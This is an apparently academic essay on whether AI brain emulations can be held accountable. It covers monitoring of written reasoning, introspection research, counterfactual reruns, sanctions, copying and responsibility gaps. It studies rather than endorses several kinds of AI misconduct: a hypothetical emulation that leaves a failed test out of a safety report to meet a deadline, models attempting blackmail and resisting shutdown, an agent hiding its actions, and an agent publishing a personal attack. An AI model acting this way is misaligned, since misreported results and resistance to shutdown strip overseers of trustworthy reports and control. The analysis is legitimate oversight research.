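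Baker and colleagues reply that written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. They are right if people treat an admission differently from a silence. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that the release date did or did not influence the emulation, and suppose its notes would never cite the date falsely. If the notes cite the date, the engineers can conclude that it influenced the emulation. If the notes don't mention the date and the emulation is as candid as Young's best model, the chance that the date influenced it falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If it is only as candid as Young's worst, the chance falls to about 38 percent, which is too high to reassure anyone. To use either figure, the engineers would also have to assume that a rate from multiple-choice questions applies to safety reports, which nobody has shown.

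### Can a model look inward?

A model writes its notes before its answer, or at least alongside it. But the engineers are asking about a report the emulation has already finished, so they need it to have some knowledge of itself. Researchers call this introspection, and they test for it by checking whether a model can report facts about itself that an outsider with the same information would miss.

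In an early experiment, *Looking Inward* (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second could, but it struggled to predict long pieces of writing such as stories, and a safety report is also long. More recently, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models predict their own behaviour better than comparable models can predict it. However, the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities they gave those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The overview calls the evidence as a whole mixed.

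Predicting one's own choices is also different from explaining them. Ana may know that she would always exclude a run with a drifting sensor, and still be wrong about why she excluded this one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a more direct test. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern that represents a concept into a model's processing, then asked the model about its own state to see whether its answer reflected the change. Lindsey found that models can sometimes answer accurately, but warns that they may also make up claims about what they are thinking.

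Following Lindsey, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a true self-report to describe the internal state correctly and to depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The study calls the second condition grounding, and it rules out lucky guesses. If the emulation would have blamed the sensor whatever had happened inside it, its explanation is not grounded, even if the sensor really was the reason.

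Passing an injection test may take less self-knowledge than it seems. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) points out that a model can often pass by noticing that something is unusual, just as a person can tell that she is ill without knowing what is wrong. The study trains models so that their reports depend on the particular signal they are asked about. The method looks promising, but the signals are very small, such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. Nobody has yet shown that a model can reliably report something as complicated as having put a release date ahead of a failed test.

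Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give two examples. In one, a model describes how it went about a piece of "creative" writing, and they argue that this is not introspection. In the other, a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, and they think this can count as a minimal case of introspection. An emulation of Ana might claim to have gone over the records twice with a cup of coffee before excluding run 17. Ana works like that, so the claim would tell the engineers about her habits rather than how the emulation made its decision.

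### Reasons that change with training and instructions

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that a model's rationale is useful to an auditor even if it misdescribes its causes. They accept that the rationale may be made up afterwards, but hold that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not the hidden process behind it. In their view, the rationale still reveals what the model prioritizes, and auditors can trace that back to its training.

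The researchers took three models with between 9 and 12 billion parameters and trained two versions of each, one on social rules about fairness and cheating collected from online communities, and the other on inverted rules, under which the model should look after itself. Each training set contained 2,894 examples. They then tested the models on 100 invented dilemmas. In half, a personal assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. In the rest, an assistant in a personnel office sees an unqualified candidate get a job through favouritism. The researchers also gave some models a general instruction to follow or break the rules.

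Training on the inverted rules moved the models' usual rationales from safety to self-interest. They borrowed respectable language for it, defending concealment as "setting boundaries", for example. An instruction could bring the self-interested rationales out or suppress them, and the models' choices and stated reasons often came apart. (It is not always clear which choice the researchers consider safe, because the dilemmas label keeping the secret as the safe option, while the findings associate concealment with the inverted rules.)

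*Follow the Norm* makes a good case for keeping rationales as evidence of how developers trained and instructed a model, but a weaker one for accepting them as the model's account of itself. Bovens's forum can dispute the information in an explanation as well as hear it. If one line of instruction can change the reasons a model gives, two instances of Ana's emulation could drop the same run and explain it differently because their instructions differed. Retraining the emulation to sound more like Ana would make its explanations more like hers, whether or not it had begun to act for her reasons.

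### People misreport their reasons too

A fair assessment of emulations should compare them with people, who can also be wrong about why they did something. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments, reviewed by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. In the best known of these, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one furthest to the right. They talked about the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned the position.

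In a 2005 study of what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch, and some explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had.

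So Ana might sincerely blame the sensor when the release date had influenced her. Smith's view can accommodate this. She considers similar findings by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that people often make moral judgements quickly and find reasons afterwards. Smith thinks a quick reaction can itself embody a judgement about what matters, and that the person who has it can be asked to defend it. She admits that no experiment has yet settled whether such reactions embody judgements.

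Ana may be wrong about what influenced her, but her emulation's explanations can go wrong in more ways. A trained emulation learns from explanations that Ana gave, including the mistaken ones, so it may repeat her mistakes. It may also have been influenced by something that never influenced Ana, even when it gives the same explanation she would.

Ana's explanation also affects what she does next, even if it is wrong. Once she has told her colleagues that she excludes runs when the sensor drifts, they will expect her to exclude drifting runs that passed, and they will want to know why if she keeps one. Even if she gives the wrong reason on Tuesday, she can be following it by Friday if she remembers what she said and cares about being consistent. If an emulation starts each job afresh, nothing inside it will hold it to the reason it gave on Tuesday.

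### Can a machine stand behind its words?

When Ana says "I stand by the pass", her colleagues have someone they can come back to with questions. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that the same words from a machine cannot give them that. They start from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take on a responsibility to give reasons for it. Most philosophers who have considered the question think that machines cannot be responsible for what they do. If both views are right, machines cannot assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe it until a person vouches for it.

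They explain this with Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A person who said this would commit herself to other claims, such as that the thing is coloured and isn't green. The parrot commits itself to nothing and works at best as a measuring instrument.

But measuring instruments give us reasons to believe things. Brandom himself allows that someone who hears a reliable parrot can infer that something red is nearby. A hermit who had checked the parrot a thousand times would have excellent evidence, though nobody had vouched for the bird. The hermit is responsible for his own belief, as Sparrow and Flenady could reply, but he would be just as responsible for a belief based on footprints, which are evidence whether or not anyone vouches for them. Sparrow and Flenady also allow that a person may vouch for a machine without understanding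 it, if she has sound judgement and has watched it prove reliable. The machine's reliability then supplies the evidence, and her word lets other people use that evidence without repeating the checks.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about who has to justify a verdict. A colleague who repeats Ana's verdict can send anyone who challenges it to Ana. If he repeats the emulation's verdict, he has nobody to send them to, and "the emulation said so" may excuse him but does not justify the verdict. This hardly matters for a routine check that the emulation has got right a thousand times. It matters a good deal for an unusual result that no test covers, because there the emulation has no record of reliability to vouch for, and such results are what the laboratory most wanted Ana's judgement for.

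The premise that machines cannot be responsible can be disputed for brain emulations. Sparrow and Flenady's reason for it is that we can make sense of remorse and punishment only for beings with expressive faces and bodies. They call this reason controversial and are wise not to rest their argument on it, because a brain emulation might have everything that produces Ana's remorse and lack only a face to express it.

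Another part of the argument is now dated. Brandom describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't leave. She doesn't connect the words with what to do about them, so she cannot really mean them. Sparrow and Flenady make a similar point about ChatGPT, which could tell users that red things are not green but could not stop at a red light. AI agents now routinely act on their own conclusions. An emulation that had called a system safe could then use it for its own work or refuse to, and the engineers would learn something from either choice. But an emulation can act consistently with a claim without owing that consistency to anyone.

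In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr examines this obligation of speakers to the people they address. A man who tells his neighbour that her bank opens on Sundays owes the truth to her in particular. Löhr thinks people cannot make sense of conversations with chatbots without describing them in terms of such obligations. But when a chatbot gives the wrong time for a film and apologises, its user can find nobody who owed her the right time. Löhr would rather broaden our notion of responsibility to include the chatbot than conclude that it never really speaks.

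Broadening a notion is easy, but doing so would help the laboratory only if the emulation also behaved as if it owed something to the people who relied on it. It would need to record who had relied on which claim, tell them when new evidence turned up, and withdraw anything else that depended on a mistake. Engineers could build and test all of this. The emulation would then be a much better source, but its readers would still disagree about whether it owed them anything. A person could agree to answer for the emulation instead, but the commitment would then be hers and not the emulation's.

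### Running the job again with one fact changed

Engineers can rerun an emulation's decision in a way that Ana's colleagues cannot rerun hers, as long as they have saved its parameters, its memory, everything it had read and the replies it got from other programs. They restore that state, change one fact, such as the release date, and let the emulation write the report again to see whether it still drops run 17. Because most models choose their words partly at random, the engineers need to repeat each version many times.

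*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition that makes this informative. A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different. Suppose the emulation has blamed the sensor, and the engineers run each version a hundred times with these results.

| What the engineers change | Reports that omit run 17, out of 100 |
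|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 |
| The log shows no sensor drift | 61 |
| The release is a month later | 9 |
| Run 17 passed | 2 |

The results count against the emulation's explanation. When the drift is removed from the log, the emulation omits the run almost as often as before, and the difference of three reports could easily be due to chance. When the release is later, it nearly always includes the run, even though the drift is still in the log. The emulation was leaving out a failure because the release was close, despite what it wrote about the sensor. The engineers would have learned this without relying on anything the emulation said about itself.

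Real results would often be harder to interpret. If the drift and the deadline were each enough to make the emulation drop the run, it would still drop the run when the engineers removed only one of them, and they would find the answer only by removing both. It is also hard to change only one fact. An emulation that learns that the release is a month away may infer that its colleagues are less anxious about the result, or that someone is testing it. The engineers can also discover only the causes they think to change.

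The engineers can apply the same method to the emulation's notes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting the written reasoning short or adding mistakes to it to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely from task to task. If the engineers deleted the sentence about the sensor and the emulation still dropped the run, that sentence probably had little to do with the decision.

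Reruns can therefore show what made a difference, which is more than anyone can usually establish about Ana, but they do not show what the emulation thought justified the omission. Suppose it started including run 17 once someone shortened the file's name. The long name would then be a cause of the omission, but nobody would think the emulation had considered it a good reason to hide a failure. Even the deadline is ambiguous, because an emulation that put it ahead of the truth might produce the same table as one that merely skimmed the records in a hurry. Ana's colleagues would want to know which it was, because they would ask her to defend a different judgement in each case.

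The table also isn't something the emulation has told anybody. In Smith's sense, an answer comes from the one who acted, who either defends the action or gives up the claim that it was right. If a perfect brain scanner revealed why Ana had dropped the run while she said nothing, her colleagues would know her reasons, but she would not have given them an answer.

The engineers could then show the emulation the table. It might insist that the drift was still a good enough reason, which they could settle from the sensor log. Or it might concede that the deadline had influenced it and should not have, which is what Hubbs means by disavowing a past act. Baum and colleagues observe that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters and correct him in conversation, but that nobody can count on conversation to change how an AI agent is disposed to act. The engineers could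 test whether it had changed the emulation by saving its state just after the concession, giving it a hundred new jobs, each with a failed run and a close deadline, and comparing the results with those of a copy that had never had the conversation. If both copies hid the failures equally often, the emulation would have said what Ana would have said without becoming any less likely to hide failures.

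## Can an emulation be sanctioned when it can be copied and reset?

Suppose the engineers have rerun the job and know that Ana's emulation left out run 17 because the release was close. The laboratory has more options than it would have with Ana herself. It can retrain the emulation, delete the instance that wrote the report, withdraw every instance from service, or restore a copy saved the day before. If the emulation owned any property, the laboratory could take that property away.

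Some of these may not be sanctions, and Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, agrees with Bovens that there is no accountability without sanctions. One of Kun's examples is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let twenty-five barons demand redress from King John of England and use force if he refused. The barons could threaten him because he had castles and lands to lose, but an emulation may have nothing comparable to lose.

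Philosophers and lawyers usually give five purposes for punishment: to deter, to give offenders what they deserve, to condemn what they did, to reform them, and to keep them from doing it again. Each purpose requires something different of the offender, so an emulation may be a suitable target for some but not others.

### Deterrence

A sanction can deter someone only if it threatens something she wants, she knows about it before she acts, and it falls on her rather than on somebody whose losses she doesn't mind. She doesn't have to feel pain, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use that fact to argue that the law should sanction AI systems directly. AI agents already change what they do when something hinders their goals. If a tool runs too slowly on old hardware, for example, an agent will move the work to the cloud. A competent agent would likewise avoid a fine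 that set back its goals, whether or not it was conscious. Arbel and colleagues have an online simulation that lets readers change the legal penalties and see how language models respond.

A model may well respond to a penalty described in its instructions. The threat of a later penalty is less certain to deter an instance that stops running as soon as it files its report. A sanction could damage Ana's career, but the instance will be gone before anyone finds the missing run. The threat could still work if the instance cared about something that outlasts it, such as the emulation's reputation or the project it was working on. A faithful copy of Ana would probably care about both.

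The sanction also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine Betty, whose identical twin gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about her twin, punishing the twin won't restrain Betty. But if each is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only the guilty twin achieves little, because the other can carry on for both. In that case, the law has to punish the pair.

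If all fifty instances of Ana's emulation share the same goals, deleting one hardly sets those goals back. But deleting an instance whose only goal is to finish its own job defeats that goal entirely. Arbel and colleagues point out that companies already face this question. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, partly because models might otherwise resist a shutdown. Preserving the weights will not remove the motive to resist if the goals belong to a single conversation rather than to the weights.

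An emulation that wanted to avoid a sanction would also have a reason to conceal what it had done. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. An emulation that handles the laboratory's test records would be well placed to conceal its actions.

### Giving an emulation something to lose

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by identifiable people but run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. The owners would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The manager could grant limited powers to other systems.

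An AI system needs computing power to pursue any goal, so the AI systems managing an A-corp would have a strong reason to protect the money that pays for it and to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, so a court could deter them by making them pay damages.

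In 2017 the European Parliament made a similar suggestion, to hold a class of "electronic persons" liable. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has instead argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mainly for crime.

An A-corp would have assets to lose, but perhaps not enough to deter it from cheating. Suppose Ana's emulation ran one that sold safety assessments. The company has $50,000 and can earn another $20,000 by passing a system on time. If a false pass has a 10 percent chance of being detected, and a court would then take all $50,000, the expected loss is only $5,000. Cheating would pay until the chance of detection reached 40 percent. The A-corp can't lose more than it owns, so the penalty would be smallest relative to the harm where a false report could do millions of dollars' worth of damage. Human companies pose the same problem, which is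 one reason the law requires insurance in some dangerous trades.

The arrangement might also make the emulation less like Ana. Her colleagues trust her partly because she doesn't write safety reports to please customers. An emulation that had to earn its own computing time would have a reason to please customers in every report. AI safety researchers have long worried that AI systems will seek resources whatever their goals. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the need for resources also gives the law a hold over these systems.

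### Retribution

Retributivists hold that wrongdoers should suffer some loss because they deserve it, in proportion to what they did. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that when robots cause harm, people will want retribution but nobody will deserve it. Culpability takes intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and a robot probably lacks the mental states these involve. Its makers often aren't culpable either, since a machine that learns can do things they neither intended nor expected. If any fault remains, a large team shares it, and no member's share matches the harm.

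Danaher distinguishes this retribution gap from a gap in compensation. The law can compensate victims by making a company liable without fault or by setting up an insurance fund. But a payment that implies no guilt won't satisfy people who want a culprit punished. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, and fines on the banks did not satisfy them. Damages paid by an A-corp would probably leave them equally dissatisfied.

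A strict retributivist can reply that there is no gap, because nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this but thinks the unmet desire to punish could still do harm, by leading people to punish scapegoats or lose confidence in the law. He thinks it could also make people more willing to listen to opponents of retribution. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the desire itself with a debunking argument, which undermines an intuition by explaining where it came from. If the argument succeeds, people have no good moral ground for the punishment they want, though they may still want it.

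Danaher's case against robot culpability is weaker for a brain emulation. One of his reasons is that successful AI programs do not work like human minds, but a brain emulation would work like one by design. He also doubts that a program can have the conscious states that many philosophers think blame requires, and this doubt applies to a brain emulation too. But even if a brain emulation could be culpable, the laboratory would have no obvious way to make the penalty fit the offence. If the engineers paused it for a year, it would notice no time passing. If they ran it alone at a hundred times normal speed for a weekend, it would experience more than six months of solitary confinement. They could also copy it first, so that one copy served the sentence while the other went on working.

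People could satisfy their desire for retribution by punishing a machine that doesn't deserve it. Danaher compares this to a scene in the British comedy *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher objects that we would only be tricking ourselves, and that manufacturers could exploit the trick by building machines to attract blame that they themselves deserve. A laboratory that deleted "Ana" as punishment after a scandal would invite the suspicion that it was deflecting blame from itself.

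### Condemnation

Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. Bystanders can understand the condemnation even if the offender can't. When a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow hanged in 1386 for killing a child, the townspeople may have learned something from it even though the sow did not. Publicly withdrawing any kind of emulation could likewise signal condemnation to the laboratory's staff.

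Other philosophers, including Antony Duff, think that punishment should communicate with the offender and lead her to repent. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that seemed to repent but didn't change its behaviour. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for building agents. When a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected its contribution, it wrote and published a personal attack on him. It then posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects without a pause. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that it could not learn from consequences. The evidence is weak, because the offence was the attack, not the submissions, but it does show that an agent can apologise without interrupting what it is doing.

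The OpenClaw case is an example of what Nguyen and colleagues call constitutive unaccountability, an arrangement in which accountability is impossible however hard people try, because no available party can fill the role. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derived twenty conditions that produce it, and they found seventeen of them in this case. Some of the conditions concern sanctions. An AI system has no legal standing, so nobody can sue it, and it is not a natural person who can bear blame. They also think that AI systems lack any understanding of punishment, which would make sanctions ineffective. In their view, better engineering cannot fix this, and people can only place the liability elsewhere or restrict where the system operates.

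Their conclusion is plausible for agents like the one on OpenClaw, but it is too broad. Legislatures gave companies legal standing and could do the same for an A-corp. A faithful brain emulation would understand a reprimand as well as Ana does. The interviews cannot settle whether such a system is possible, and some of those who said that AI was beyond sanction gave no argument. One engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail", which is true but does not rule out any other sanction.

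### Is retraining punishment or repair?

A strategy adviser told Nguyen and colleagues that if people can't rehabilitate a machine, punishing it is probably pointless. Yet engineers routinely change how models behave by giving unwanted outputs a negative reward, so that training adjusts the weights to make those outputs less likely.

Retraining belongs to Strawson's objective stance, which suggests that it is not punishment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as something unpleasant that an authority intentionally imposes on an offender for an offence. The engineers would retrain Ana's emulation even if it had only mis-sorted a file, and they would retrain instances that had left nothing out. They would be responding to a fault rather than an offence, so Hart's definition also implies that retraining is repair, not punishment.

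Kun also separates updates to an AI system from the sanction, making them a later stage. Kun thinks the updates are the real aim, since accountability exists to improve future conduct. But updates can also come first, as an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants, shows. In 2020, the auditors agreed to give the company thirty days to deal with any problems before they published their findings, and publication was the only sanction. Under that arrangement, a company could repair its software and still have to answer publicly for what had been wrong with it. If the laboratory quietly retrains Ana's emulation, the emulation is repaired but nobody is sanctioned.

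Retraining may also fix less than the engineers hope. Arbel and colleagues compare it to scolding a puppy that urinates indoors. The puppy may learn only to avoid the living room and still urinate in the bedroom. Similarly, an emulation that no longer omits failed runs from safety reports might still omit failed experiments from a progress report.

Repair is not always the kinder option. Herbert Morris argued in 1968 that people have a right to be punished rather than treated. Punishment responds to what someone chose to do and leaves her to decide how to live afterwards, while treatment may change her without involving her choices. Ana would keep her character if she lost her job, but if the engineers retrained a brain emulation of her to care less about deadlines, they would be doing something like what the dean did to Beth, even if the change improved the emulation.

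McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist who thinks the effects of holding people responsible help to justify the practice. On this reading, resentment and retraining can have the same aim, but resentment works through the other person's understanding. The laboratory could also try to reform the emulation this way, by confronting it with the rerun results, but only if it will remember the conversation. If the emulation starts each job afresh, the laboratory can reform it only by retraining it.

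### Withdrawal, deletion and reset

Preventing an offender from repeating an offence does not depend on the offender's mind. A climbing club can retire a worn rope, and a laboratory can withdraw any kind of emulation from safety work. But withdrawing every copy of an emulation is difficult. Dismissing Ana removes one person, but deleting the instance that wrote the report leaves forty-nine other instances, the saved copies, and any model that developers have since trained on its work. If the developers have published the weights, nobody can recall them. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenClaw has no central switch for turning off its agents.

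Deletion also destroys evidence. The engineers had to restart the instance from its saved state to find out why it left out the run, and others may want to check their results. The laboratory should therefore keep a sealed copy of the instance, even if it never intends to use it again.

Resetting the emulation to the previous day's copy removes the offender without punishing it or repairing anything. A reset is tempting because it seems to undo the offence, since the restored copy has not left out a run and remembers nothing about it. But that copy has the same tendencies, and would probably leave the run out again if the engineers gave it the same records and deadline.

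### Which copies are to blame?

Suppose the engineers save a copy of the emulation on Monday evening. On Tuesday morning they start fifty instances from it, and that afternoon instance 12 leaves out run 17. On Wednesday, before anyone has noticed, they make two copies of instance 12 to speed up its next job. The Monday copy, the other forty-nine instances and the two Wednesday copies are extremely similar to instance 12.

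Philosophers have discussed a human version of this, called fission, in which one person becomes two. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that surgeons divide his brain and put one half into the body of each of his two identical brothers. Two people wake up, each with his character and memories. He can't be both, because they are two people, and he has no better claim to be one than the other. Parfit concludes that he is neither, but that fission is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is the continuity of memory, intention and character. David Lewis argued instead that two people had shared one body all along and separated only at the operation.

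Suppose a man steals a watch the week before such an operation. On Lewis's view, both survivors stole it. On Parfit's view, neither is strictly the thief, but both are continuous with him in a way that could plausibly justify blaming them. If one survivor steals another watch the week after the operation, the other is not guilty of that theft on either view.

The two Wednesday copies are therefore to blame for the missing run if instance 12 is, since each continues from it and remembers what it did. The other forty-nine instances and the Monday copy are not to blame, because they separated from it before the omission. But if the emulation had already decided by Monday to leave out failures whenever a release was close, all fifty instances began the day with that decision and could share the blame for making it, although only one carried it out.

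When several survivors inherit the blame for stealing a watch, some penalties apply only once, while others apply to each survivor. The victim is owed the price of one watch, however many survivors there are. But if the theft disqualifies someone from working as a guard, it should disqualify every survivor.

John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that it would be wrong to punish one twin for what the other did merely because they looked alike. The instances are also alike on the inside, but that is still not a reason to hold one responsible for another's act. An instance can be at fault for its own part, for example if it read instance 12's draft, noticed the gap and said nothing.

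Sometimes nobody can tell which of two people acted. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian court that ordered both identical twins to pay child support, because a DNA test couldn't show which of them was the father and neither would admit it. The order provided for the child, but only one of the men was the father. Good logs should usually show a laboratory which copy of an emulation acted, so it should rarely have to hold both responsible.

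### Five false reports in 5,000

The forty-nine other instances may have avoided blame only because they had different records to read. Engineers can find out by running the emulation many times in the offender's situation, whereas with people we usually have to guess what someone else would have done.

Suppose an emulation of a researcher falsifies one report in every thousand, and each run is independent of the others. In 5,000 runs, it would produce five false reports on average. The chance that all 5,000 reports are honest is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance of at least one false report is about 99.3 percent. A human researcher with the same tendency who wrote twenty reports a year for thirty years would have only about a 45 percent chance of falsifying any.

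At this scale it makes more sense to judge the disposition the instances share than any single act. If the engineers delete the five instances that filed false reports and change nothing else, they should expect five more false reports in the next 5,000 runs. If they reduce the rate to one in 10,000, they should expect an average of half a false report in 5,000 runs, with about a 39 percent chance of at least one. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 test runs without a false report.

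Real runs may not be independent. Suppose the 5,000 runs come in fifty batches of a hundred, and every run in a batch reads the same data. Each batch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing something that leads all hundred instances to falsify their reports. The expected number of false reports is still five, but the chance of getting any is about 5 percent. When it happens, the laboratory gets a hundred false reports that all agree, so comparing them with one another will not expose the problem.

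Judging a disposition may seem unfair to the instances that never acted on it. Human law is reluctant to punish people for their dispositions, partly because dispositions are hard to measure and partly because people can resist them. The engineers can measure this one, and the rate of false reports already reflects any resistance. But the disposition justifies only forward-looking measures, such as retraining and withdrawal, because retribution for it would punish about 4,995 instances that had written honest reports. If the laboratory knew the rate and started the runs anyway, it accepted about five false reports in advance, and the people who made that decision are answerable for it.

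### An emulation that can suffer

Retribution usually depends on the offender being able to suffer. If the emulation can't suffer, contempt and solitary confinement don't punish it. If it can, then people can also wrong it, and the laboratory would have made it to work without pay, given it a character it did not choose, and then hurt it for acting on that character.

Arbel and colleagues offer a way out of the first half of the dilemma by arguing that a sanction needs only to frustrate an agent's goals. Such a sanction could deter, but it would not achieve retribution or repentance. It may also still raise the moral problem. Goldstein, one of those colleagues, has argued elsewhere with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that some AI systems may have wellbeing, and on some theories a being's life goes worse whenever its desires are frustrated, whether or not it feels anything.

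The second half of the dilemma also applies to people. Ana can suffer, but the laboratory could dismiss her without wronging her if it had good evidence, gave her a hearing and kept the penalty proportionate. It could give a brain emulation the same protections. But Morris thought punishment was fair partly because offenders benefit from other people's self-restraint while failing to restrain themselves. An emulation that has no pay, no free time and no right to leave receives few of those benefits. To punish it fairly, the laboratory might first have to give it a decent life, which would greatly reduce the advantage of using fifty tireless instances. Copying also makes a mistake more harmful, because a painful sanction for a shared disposition would hurt forty-nine instances for a run that one of them left out.

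Nobody may know whether a particular emulation can suffer, so the laboratory should prefer measures it could defend either way. It could take the emulation off safety assessments, publish a correction to the emulation's report, and check its later work. These steps protect the people who rely on the emulation even if it feels nothing, and if it does have feelings, it goes through roughly what Ana would in its place. Deletion is harder to defend because it protects people little better than withdrawal does and, if the emulation is someone, may kill her. The engineers can instead leave the emulation switched off and keep the file.

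## Who answers for an emulation that cannot answer for itself?

Suppose the fault from run 17 turns up again after the release, and a hospital that uses the system gives a patient the wrong drug. The engineers can tell the patient's family that they have switched off Ana's emulation and kept the file, but the family wants someone to answer for what happened. The candidates are the laboratory that released the system, the manager who gave the emulation the job, the outside firm that built the emulation, and Ana herself. Some philosophers think that in a case like this, perhaps none of them is responsible.

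### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He starts from the common view that someone is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control it and foresee how it will behave. The makers and operators of ordinary machines can usually do both. But a machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, and sometimes neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does. The machine cannot be responsible either, so in such cases nobody is responsible for the harm it causes.

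Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it out did not choose these soldiers as the target. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the programmers or the officer. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

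In the story so far, the family has an easy case against the laboratory because nobody checked the report before the release, which was ordinary carelessness. The argument for a gap concerns harm that happens even though everyone took care. Suppose instead that the builders had run 3,000 test jobs without a false report, enough to be 95 percent confident that false reports occur in fewer than one in a thousand jobs. Suppose also that the manager had read the report and compared a sample of the runs with the raw records, but the sample did not include run 17. It would then be much harder to say who did anything wrong.

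Even then, the argument fits emulations less well than it fits other learning machines. The laboratory gave the emulation the job because it expected the emulation to judge results as Ana would, so it can hardly claim that nobody could predict the emulation's behaviour. It can claim that nobody could have predicted this omission, but that is a weaker excuse, because the laboratory's own tests had not ruled out an occasional false report.

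### Several ways to hold someone responsible

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard argues that no gap exists because people can hold someone responsible in several ways and can turn to another when one fails. His *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) extends this argument to machines. People already fine companies, although a company is unlikely to respond with anything like remorse, and they could similarly sanction or correct an AI system. Tigard grants that this differs from the fuller responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions may not work on a system more intelligent than humans.

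This fairly describes what the engineers do when they correct the emulation, but the family gains little from it. A fine on a company works because the people who run it lose money and can explain themselves. If the engineers penalise the emulation, still only the four candidates could explain themselves to the family, and Tigard's argument about machines does not establish which of them should.

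Tigard has argued elsewhere that doctors should often take the blame for medical errors, even for harm that nobody could have avoided. By the same reasoning, the manager could take the blame for the emulation's report. But a person probably cannot become blameworthy by offering to take the blame.

### Making yourself answerable

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and asks whether people can close them by declaring themselves responsible. Declarations sometimes create duties, as a promise does. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander should accept, as a condition of her post, blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons might do. Kiener replies that blame depends on fault. People can blame a commander who was at fault whether or not she made a declaration, and a declaration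 cannot make it fitting to blame her if she was not.

Under strict liability, the law convicts people who are not at fault. But Kiener points out that strict liability usually covers minor offences that carry little stigma, and places the burdens of a risky activity on those who gain most from it. A commander held liable for a massacre would be severely stigmatised for a risk she took on her country's behalf.

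In Kiener's view, people can take on answerability, a duty to explain to those harmed what happened, and often also to apologise, ask how they are, and prevent a repetition. Kiener models this on David Owens's account, on which promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Someone who has suffered harm has a similar interest. The patient's family wants somebody to owe them an explanation, not just volunteer one, so that they can insist on it or let the matter drop.

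Only people who took part in developing or using the system have this power. If a stranger claimed responsibility, the family might feel insulted or suspect that he was shielding someone. Among those who took part, the offer means more from someone who was close to the harm or contributed a lot to it. The manager was closest, but the builders may have contributed more.

If the manager tells the family he will answer for the report, he has to find out why the run is missing, explain why he gave the job to an emulation, and show them what has changed. They still have no grounds to blame him if he took proper care. He cannot tell them what justified leaving the run out, because he didn't leave it out. At best he can show them the results of the reruns.

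He may say nothing. Kiener concedes that the gap may remain if people are free not to use this power, and suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. The laboratory could decide that whoever assigns a safety assessment must answer for it. This rule is sensible, but a laboratory could comply on paper by having assessments assigned by a junior employee who has no authority to stop a release.

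### Why journals refuse AI authors

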